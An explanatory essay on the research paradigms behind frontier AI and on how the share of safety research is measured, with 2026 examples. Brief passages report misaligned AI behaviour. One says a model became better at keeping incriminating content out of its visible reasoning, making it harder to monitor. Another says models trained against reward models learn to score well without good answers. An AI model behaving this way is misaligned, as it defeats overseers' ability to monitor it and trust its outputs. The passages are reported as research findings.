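# Which research approaches produce advanced AI, and how much effort goes into making it safe

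## Capability research, safety research and how the two are compared

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) includes two kinds of work that people often contrast. Capability research mainly aims to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same things more cheaply, for example by teaching a model to write longer computer programs. Explicit safety research has the stated main aim of preventing or reducing harm from AI systems, for example by studying whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon and how to prevent that.

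Estimates of how much safety research is done alongside capability research vary a good deal with what one counts. The comparison also raises other questions. Which approaches to building AI are likely to produce systems that can do most of what people can do, and who pursues them? Does safety work deal with the kinds of AI those people are building? Why do companies spend what they do on safety, and how much should go to it?

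### General capabilities and research paradigms

General capabilities mean competence across most of the intellectual tasks that people do. A system that has them is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though people disagree about where AGI begins. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Because this definition concerns paid work and requires autonomy, a system could be very good at most intellectual tasks and still not meet it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" when the company released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 independent experts helped to write, uses the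 looser term "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a variety of tasks. The term covers chatbots, image generators and some models of proteins, most of which nobody would call AGI.

A research paradigm is a shared approach to building AI, with its own methods, measures of success and community. One paradigm is building ever larger neural networks. Another is symbolic AI, in which people write down rules and facts for a program to reason with. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) characterises the current paradigm by learning and search, two ways of turning large amounts of computation and data into capability, and assumes that it will stay dominant for the foreseeable future. This assumption matters for safety. A system that learns from a signal about whether its actions are good needs that signal to be accurate, so providing an accurate signal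 is a major part of DeepMind's safety plan. Part of that work might no longer apply if another paradigm took over.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest current level of general capability. Its models are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units. Numbers called weights set the strength of each connection. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on examples, so nobody writes the rules that the model ends up following.

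Developers start building a model by collecting text and other material, removing duplicates and cleaning up the rest. Most of this is capability work, since better data make a better model. But the same filters can also remove dangerous knowledge. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* lists data filtering as one of the main safeguards in its survey of how developers try to stop people from using models for purposes such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

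Pretraining comes next, and is the first and broadest stage of training. The model learns to predict text and other data from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. Here too the effort goes mainly into capability, and the safety work concerns the choice of training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model, includes changes to the mix of pretraining data among the improvements in alignment (getting a system to act as its developer intends).

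Many developers now add a stage called midtraining. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes one such stage at the chip company NVIDIA. It is meant to prepare the base model for later training as an agent, a system that plans and uses tools with little human help. The model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens (word fragments), many of them from software engineering, including whole code repositories, histories of changes and build logs. A small share consists of records of AI agents at work. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) also presents midtraining as capability work, used to improve specific knowledge and capabilities.

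Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers to a curated set of prompts. Reinforcement learning follows: the model generates answers, these are scored, and training adjusts the model towards the ones that scored well. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) distinguishes two sources for the score: a second model that has learned what people prefer, and an automatic check, which works for tasks like mathematics where a program can verify the result. In practice, developers may repeat these stages. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its step-by-step reasoning, went through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, more fine-tuning on its own best outputs, and then reinforcement learning again. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, describes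 the process for frontier models as a loop.

Safety work and capability work use the same post-training methods. Developers can make a model more capable by rewarding it for correct proofs, and safer by rewarding it for refusing a request for a nerve agent. They also make it safer by training it against jailbreaks, which are prompts that people design to get around its refusals. For Astra, OpenAI used an automated attacker called GPT-Red to generate hostile prompts and trained the model to withstand them.

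Developers alternate between post-training and testing until the results satisfy them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers tests of software engineering and mathematics as well as biological risk, cyberattacks and alignment. These tests are hard to sort into capability tests and safety tests. For example, Anthropic judges a risk by testing how well a model finds security flaws, which is a capability. The company ran most of the tests itself but also brought in outside evaluators whose findings contribute to the decision to launch.

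To release a model, developers combine it with other software, such as tools it can use and filters that block harmful requests. The filters can greatly change what a customer gets. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable blocks certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those blocks for users Anthropic has vetted. Developers also have to decide whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. After release, OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever it uses tools on a customer's behalf, at what the company calls "significant compute cost". This monitoring is clearly safety work, but it may not count as research.

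Some safety work now comes well before release. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are emerging earlier, while a model is still in development. OpenAI tested Astra's alignment before letting its own staff use the model, and at first restricted that use. In September 2026 the company argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

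### When one project is both kinds of research

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of work that counts as both capability research and safety research. Human raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A reward model learns from many of these choices to predict which answer people would prefer. The main model then trains using the reward model's scores, so the raters don't have to read every answer.

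*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that researchers first developed reinforcement learning from human feedback as a safety technique. But it also made models more likely to respond helpfully, which is what customers pay for. Improving the method looks like safety research if raters compare answers to requests for dangerous instructions, and like product development if they compare how clearly two answers explain a tax form, though the same raters and code could serve for both. Delaney and colleagues accept that safety and capability research have no clear boundary.

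Capability spillover is the gain in capability that a piece of safety research also brings. Capability research can also improve or worsen safety. OpenAI credits training in step-by-step reasoning with helping its models follow safety rules. But it also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there, which makes the model harder to monitor.

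One option is to classify research by its effect. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes asking whether work improves the balance between safety and capability, so a method that raises both together would earn no special credit. *Safetywashing* (2024) gives a reason for such a test. Scores on some safety benchmarks rise along with general capability, so a company seeking good publicity or a researcher seeking a grant can present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

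In principle, it seems right to count human feedback as safety research insofar as it makes models safer than their capability alone would predict. But measuring that takes experiments, and it is hard to see how anyone could run them for thousands of papers or employees. A stated aim is much easier to find, since it usually appears in an abstract or a job description. Classifying work by its stated aim, however, includes work that only claims to be about safety and excludes work that reduces harm but isn't described as safety research. It also leaves open how broadly to define "harm". Delaney and colleagues looked only for work relevant to large-scale misuse and accidents, whereas the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) also includes topics such as bias and explainability.

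### Papers, people, money and compute

A safety share is the amount of safety work divided by a stated total in the same unit. The unit can be papers, people, money or compute (the computing power used to train, test and run models).

Papers are public, so anyone can check how a count sorted them, but a count misses research that companies keep to themselves. Delaney and colleagues list several reasons companies do this: a result that makes models both safer and more capable would help competitors, details of a defence could help attackers, and sometimes nobody wants to write a paper. Publishing some defences against attack is riskier than publishing studies of a model's inner workings, so paper counts probably overrepresent the less risky topics. Companies keep capability research secret too, so it isn't clear whether counts overstate or understate safety's share. Counts also give a short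 workshop paper the same weight as one that took twenty people a year.

A headcount measures the work more directly. Counting full-time equivalents (FTEs) accounts for part-time work by treating two half-time researchers as one. Deciding whom to count is harder. Anthropic uses outside platforms to find crowd workers who compare answers, evaluate safety and attack its models, and a count of Anthropic's staff could miss all of them. An engineer who keeps the training cluster running may support both safety and capability experiments. A headcount also leaves out automated work, such as the attacks GPT-Red writes, which human testers would otherwise have to think up.

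Measuring effort in money makes it possible to add up salaries, grants and chips, but the figures depend on what organisations disclose. If a foundation publishes every grant while a company reports a single figure for all research, the count covers the foundation well and the company hardly at all. Careless addition can also count the same dollar twice when a donor funds an intermediary that funds a university group. The total used for comparison needs as much care as the safety spending. For example, the salaries of safety researchers are not comparable to the full cost of data centres, many of which serve customers.

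Compute matters because safety teams can't run experiments on large models without it. Comparisons often count only R&D compute, which goes to research and training rather than to serving customers. This excludes OpenAI's monitoring of Astra while customers use it, however much compute that monitoring uses. When a training run rewards helpfulness and harmlessness together, there is no natural way to divide its compute between the two. Compute also understates theoretical research. Ten theorists who publish often but run few experiments would look like a large group by number of papers and a negligible one by compute.

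### An invented laboratory

Even with a single measure, the share of effort that goes to safety can vary several-fold depending on which total is used. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, including 400 researchers, 160 of whom work on frontier models. If its safety team consists of 40 of those 160, the team makes up 4% of all staff, 10% of researchers and 25% of researchers working on frontier models.

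| Total used | Number of staff, safety team included | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| All staff | 1,000 | 4% |
| Research staff | 400 | 10% |
| Staff working on frontier models | 160 | 25% |

All three shares are correct, but a company that wants to look careful has a reason to quote 25%, and a critic has a reason to quote 4%. The all-staff share can also change for reasons unrelated to research. If the laboratory hires 500 salespeople, the all-staff share drops to 2.7% even though the safety team stays the same.

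The numerator can also vary. Suppose 30 of the other researchers on frontier models run the human-feedback training. Someone who counts that as safety research would get 70 people out of 160, or 44%. If instead half of the original safety team spend half their time on product work, the team supplies 30 FTEs of safety research, or 3% of all staff time. Someone else might compare the 40 safety staff with the 120 others who work on frontier models and report "33%", which is the ratio of safety staff to the others, not their share of the total.

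## How scaled neural networks became the leading approach

Most of the money and talent in capability research now goes into building large neural networks and training them on as much data, with as many chips, as developers can afford. For the first few decades of AI research, the leading approach was symbolic AI. At Stanford in the 1970s, for example, researchers interviewed doctors and turned their answers into several hundred if-then rules for MYCIN, a program that recommended treatments for bacterial infections. MYCIN could list the rules behind each recommendation. But somebody had to write every rule, and for many abilities, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, nobody knew what the rules were.

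Neural networks are almost as old. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 learned to sort simple patterns from examples. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with one layer of adjustable weights can't compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Networks with more layers can compute these functions, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train them that works backwards from an error to find how much each weight contributed to it. But computers were still slow and data sets small, so other methods often did better for another twenty years.

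That changed in 2012 with ImageNet, a contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network with 60 million weights, which they had trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs for about a week using two graphics cards made for video games. Given five guesses per photograph, it missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most of the ideas in the network dated from the 1980s and 1990s, and the main change since then was the amount of data and computing power available. Other researchers in computer vision soon switched to neural networks.

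Language took longer, partly because the usual networks processed text one word at a time, which makes poor use of chips that do thousands of calculations at once. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), by Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues at Google, introduced the transformer, which processes all the words of a training passage together. For each word, the network scores how relevant the other words are, converts the scores into proportions that add up to one, and mixes in information from the other words in those proportions. In "the trophy didn't fit in the suitcase because it was too big", the network can learn to draw heavily on "trophy" when processing "it". OpenAI's GPT-3, a transformer from 2020 with 175 billion weights, could translate or answer questions when given a few examples in its prompt, so a company could now train one network and sell it for many purposes.

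### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for this approach in "The Bitter Lesson", a short essay from March 2019. He starts from the falling price of computation. Researchers usually plan as if they will always have the computers they have now, so building in what people know about the problem seems the obvious way to improve a program. This helps at first, but over a slightly longer period far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks two kinds of method, search and learning, can make use of almost unlimited computation.

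The essay's evidence is historical. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by searching enormous numbers of positions, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how human players think. Sutton describes similar outcomes in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter because the researchers whose methods lost had usually put years of careful thought into their programs.

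Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, replied within days in "A Better Lesson", pointing out that people had built a good deal of knowledge into the successful vision networks too. Their designers had wired in the fact that a cat is still a cat when it moves to another part of the picture, so the networks didn't have to learn it. People also chose the architectures and labelled the data. Brooks added that computation was no longer getting cheaper at the old rate, and that huge networks use a lot of energy. Max Welling, a machine learning researcher, argued that learning works when there is enough data of the right kind, but that a self-driving car will meet situations that hardly appear in its data and may need a built-in model of the world to handle them.

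The essay also takes its examples from fields where the computation-heavy method had already won, so it can't show how often that happens. Results since 2019 have supported Sutton much more than Brooks, at least in language, code and mathematics, though Brooks was right that the approach would be expensive. Sutton himself doesn't regard language models as a clean example of the lesson, because they begin by imitating human-written text instead of learning from their own experience.

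### A formula for the returns to scale

"The Bitter Lesson" gives no estimate of how much improvement a given amount of computation will buy. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI found that the error of language models fell smoothly and predictably as the models, data and compute grew. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and fitted this scaling law:

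loss = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. N is the number of parameters, which are mostly the network's weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from limited data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

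Chinchilla, the model DeepMind built to test the law, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Raising 70 billion to the power 0.34 gives about 4,870, so the penalty for size is 406.4/4,870, or 0.083. Raising 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 gives about 2,520, so the penalty for data is 410.7/2,520, or 0.163. The predicted loss is 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. This is a "perplexity" of e^1.94, or about 7, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

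DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Training it took a similar amount of compute, yet the formula predicts a higher loss of 1.99. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on most tests. Developers had been building models that were too large for the amount of data they were trained on.

The formula also predicts diminishing returns. Doubling both Chinchilla's parameters and its training data takes about four times the compute and lowers the predicted loss by 0.046. Doubling both again, which takes another fourfold increase in compute, lowers it by only 0.038.

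The published constants turned out to be somewhat wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered the data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. These give Chinchilla a loss of 1.97, hardly different from before, but the penalty for data drops from 0.163 to 0.075, a little below the penalty for size. The old constants implied that, for the same budget, Chinchilla should have been smaller and been trained on more text. With the new constants it was about the right size, which agrees with the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter that people had taken from the original paper.

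Scaling laws appeal to companies mainly because they make a huge investment less risky. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth as much compute. Symbolic AI researchers never had anything comparable to show investors. Scaling laws also imply an advantage for whoever can buy the most chips.

### What loss reveals about abilities

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argues that progress at predicting text is the key to understanding progress in AI. Developers use many techniques, but in his view most of them harness the intelligence that comes from training one predictor on a very large body of data. Pachocki also calls the predictor a compressor, because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A program that can predict a text well can store it in less space by using short codes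 for whatever it predicts is likely. If he is right, AI development depends on a single paradigm more than the variety of AI products would suggest.

Kaplan (2026), who worked on the 2020 scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is a good guide to how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the formula doesn't give the loss at which a model will be able to prove a theorem or find a security flaw. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with either task. When OpenAI published its models' losses, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the remark in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and adds that losses are hard to compare between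 companies because they depend on the test text and on how a model divides text into tokens.

Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect anything that happens after pretraining. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

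### Learning from answers that a program can check

The second source of gains is reinforcement learning in which the score comes from an automatic check, such as running tests on a piece of code. A typical version works like this:

1. The developer gives the model a problem and has it write, say, eight attempts, each with its reasoning spelled out before the answer.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
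3. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average. If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below.
4. The algorithm changes the weights so that the model becomes more likely to write what it wrote in the attempts above the average, and less likely to write what it wrote in the others.
5. The developer repeats this with a great many problems.

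If checking its work or starting again leads the model to more right answers, training makes those habits more common, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. DeepSeek applied this method directly to a base model and reported in 2025 that the model's success rate on a difficult American mathematics competition had risen from 15.6% to 71%. The model also learned to write much longer solutions.

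The method depends on good pretraining because the base model has to succeed at least occasionally. If all eight attempts at a problem are wrong, their scores all equal the average and the model learns nothing from it. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly builds on large predictors rather than replacing them.

More computing at answer time also helps, because the model can reason for longer or make many attempts. If each independent attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 60 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. But extra attempts are only useful if one can tell which succeeded. A program can pick out the correct proof from 60 candidates, but picking out the best of 60 business strategies is harder.

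A program that checks answers is therefore useful both in training and when the model is in use. It also costs little to run and can run continuously. Where no such program exists, developers can use a reward model, but training hard against one tends to teach the main model to get high scores whether or not its answers are good. Other tasks take too long to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction, which may take years to prove good or bad.

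Even automated tests can overstate the quality of an AI system's work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked software maintainers to review code fixes that AI agents had written and that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes, according to METR's *Notes* for March 2026.

It is hard to say exactly how much of recent progress comes from this second source. The research group Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures accelerated around the time reasoning models appeared. The exception was a coding benchmark that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't concentrated on. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning drove the acceleration, but developers were also using more compute at answer time in the same months, and the data can't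 separate the two effects.

### The pace of progress in 2026

OpenAI has published losses for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same unseen code from the company's own software. The loss changed little between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from work done after pretraining, as Mowshowitz points out. Pretraining then began to improve again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated for METR that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. With compute growing steadily, improvement should slow under a scaling law, because each doubling of compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

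The fast rate may be due to AI beginning to speed up the research. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) gives a more mundane explanation, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated improvements at once. This seems quite plausible, and it would mean that the fast rate is partly catching up and may not last. The philosopher Toby Ord has also worried that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that it had little test data.

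Broad indexes of capability don't show the same break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized on December 5 that this may be because models differ in how well they use a longer answer, which pretraining loss doesn't capture.

METR's better-known measure is the time horizon. The researchers give an AI agent a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimate how long a skilled person would need for each one, in most cases by paying people to try it. They then fit a curve for the probability that the agent succeeds:

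probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs, k is how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading h as the time an agent can work alone, since agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length and always failed on another third.

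In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of checkable tasks, with a doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a forecast from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and could no longer grow so fast. The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026.

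The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The human times are a particular problem for long tasks, because only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's previous set had measured times, as METR (2026) acknowledged. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

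Some of the largest gains have been in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, along with versions for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The VP versus VNP problem, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, had been open since the late 1970s.

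### Where the approach is still weak

Results on open-ended work are different. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six recent models tasks from Epoch AI's own work and had their output graded by hand. No model met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempt, had trouble picking out the key findings, and preferred their own output to better work by people. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, though the two are nearly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. The tasks came from a single research group, but METR found something similar when it asked models to design new evaluations for its own staff, who judged none of them useful.

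Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) goes further, arguing that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI, using an 80% success threshold instead of 50%. For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. The internal horizons are roughly 10 minutes.

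A gap in this direction is expected, because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and need no background knowledge, whereas real work depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. The size of the gap is less certain, because Naam had to estimate the 80% benchmark horizons from another index, and some of the tasks employees give AI may be impossible for anyone. But even if the gap were only tenfold, a 27-hour horizon would be a poor guide to how much of a researcher's job AI can do.

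### AI that does AI research

Frontier developers now use their models to help build the next ones. This extends the approach of scaling neural networks, since the models mostly improve the code, data and training methods for more models of the same kind. The models are suited to this work because much of AI research consists of tasks with checkable results, such as making a program run faster.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* contains the most detailed company data. By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Writing code is only part of an engineer's job. If it takes half of the engineer's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the engineer can work at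 most twice as fast, unless extra code can substitute for some of the other work. Thomas Kwa of METR argues that under standard economic assumptions the figures still imply that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, though others at METR disagree.

Anthropic also tests each new model by asking it to speed up the same program, which trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, Claude agents worked on how a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and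 the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the suggestion of November 2025's best model to the researcher's choice 51% of the time. For April 2026's best model, the figure was 64%. These percentages overstate how well the models choose compared with researchers, since the test only includes moments when the researcher had chosen badly.

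None of this evidence directly measures how much faster AI as a whole is advancing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR studied the question with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest earlier rate, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it.

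Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But METR has criticised Anthropic before. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report found that a staff survey was too small and too crude to support the report's conclusion about automated research. That makes METR's more recent finding easier to trust, though it is still one finding about one company.

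In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Its newest model was above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment. But a few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said in an interview covered by The News International that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. Anthropic may be ahead in this respect, or the two companies may be measuring different things. The share of code that AI writes is high at both companies, so it is clearly a bad measure of acceleration.

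Whether the acceleration will reinforce itself depends on more than the models' skill. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages: better models supply more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson sees strong new evidence for the first stage. The second is less certain, because experiments also require compute, and a laboratory with unlimited AI labour would still have a limited number of chips. A twofold speed-up without an obvious compute shortage counts against the view that compute would stop the process almost at once. But a shortage could still come later, and researchers may only be able to discover some improvements by training at a larger scale.

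## Other approaches, and what researchers expect

Some researchers think the weaknesses of large language models come from their design and that more data and chips won't remove them, so they are working on several other approaches. By spring 2026, investors had put more than a billion dollars into each of two start-ups pursuing such approaches, and language model developers had adopted many of the ideas.

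### Predictive world models

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta, has long argued that a machine can't learn how the physical world works from text alone. He also doubts that a system that writes one token at a time can carry out long plans. If each token independently has a small chance e of sending the answer irrecoverably wrong, an answer of n tokens stays right with probability (1 − e)^n. For e = 0.001, this is 37% after 1,000 tokens and less than 1% after 5,000.

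LeCun's arithmetic is right, but it probably rests on wrong assumptions. Reasoning models often notice a mistake and go back, so one wrong token needn't ruin everything after it. Models can also finish software tasks that take a skilled person many hours, which would be hard to explain if errors built up the way LeCun described.

LeCun's alternative is a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change, including in response to an action. One could train such a network to predict every pixel of the next video frame, but much of the detail, such as how the leaves on a tree will move, is unpredictable and doesn't matter. In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a summary of what happens instead. For video, training works roughly like this:

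1. The developer hides parts of a clip.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible parts into lists of numbers that summarise them.
3. Another network, the predictor, uses those numbers to guess the summary of the hidden parts.
4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder computes the real summary from the whole clip, and the training algorithm adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the difference.

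The slow copy helps to prevent collapse, a failure in which the encoder gives every clip the same summary. The model could then predict every summary perfectly without learning anything about the clips.

The best-known result is Meta's V-JEPA 2 from June 2025. Meta trained it on over a million hours of internet video and then on about 62 hours of recordings from robot arms, so that it could predict the effects of an arm's movements. To plan, the system predicts the outcomes of many sequences of movements, picks the sequence whose outcome is closest to a picture of the goal, makes the first movement and plans again. In laboratories where Meta had collected no training data, the arms picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80% of attempts, depending on the object. This is impressive for so little robot data, but the researchers had to supply pictures of the intermediate steps,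 and moving objects is still far from general capabilities.

LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and co-founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 from investors including Nvidia and Jeff Bezos's investment firm. Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said it would begin with fundamental research and, unlike other start-ups, could not release a product within months.

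Larger companies also build world models, though often of a different kind. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (2025) generates the pixels of a scene that a person or an AI agent can move around in, so it could be used to train agents. Language models may also learn something like a world model without anyone designing one. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. This weakens the claim that predicting sequences of symbols can only teach a machine about symbols, though it doesn't refute LeCun, because a board game is much simpler than the physical world.

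### Agents that learn from their own experience

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that AI is running out of useful human data. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. Silver and Sutton say a system that imitates people can approach human competence in many subjects but can't learn what no person has yet discovered. They want agents to generate their own data by acting, and to learn from the results.

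A chatbot handles mostly short, separate conversations, whereas an experiential agent would keep learning over months or years. Its rewards would come from measurable events in the world rather than a person's opinion of its answer. Silver and Sutton give the example of a health assistant whose reward combines a user's resting heart rate, hours of sleep and step count. The user's feedback would adjust how the reward combines these measures, in case the agent pursued them in a way the user disliked.

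An agent that waits months for a result needs some way to learn in the meantime. Sutton's best-known contribution to reinforcement learning, temporal-difference learning, does this by updating one estimate with the next:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (reward + next estimate − old estimate)

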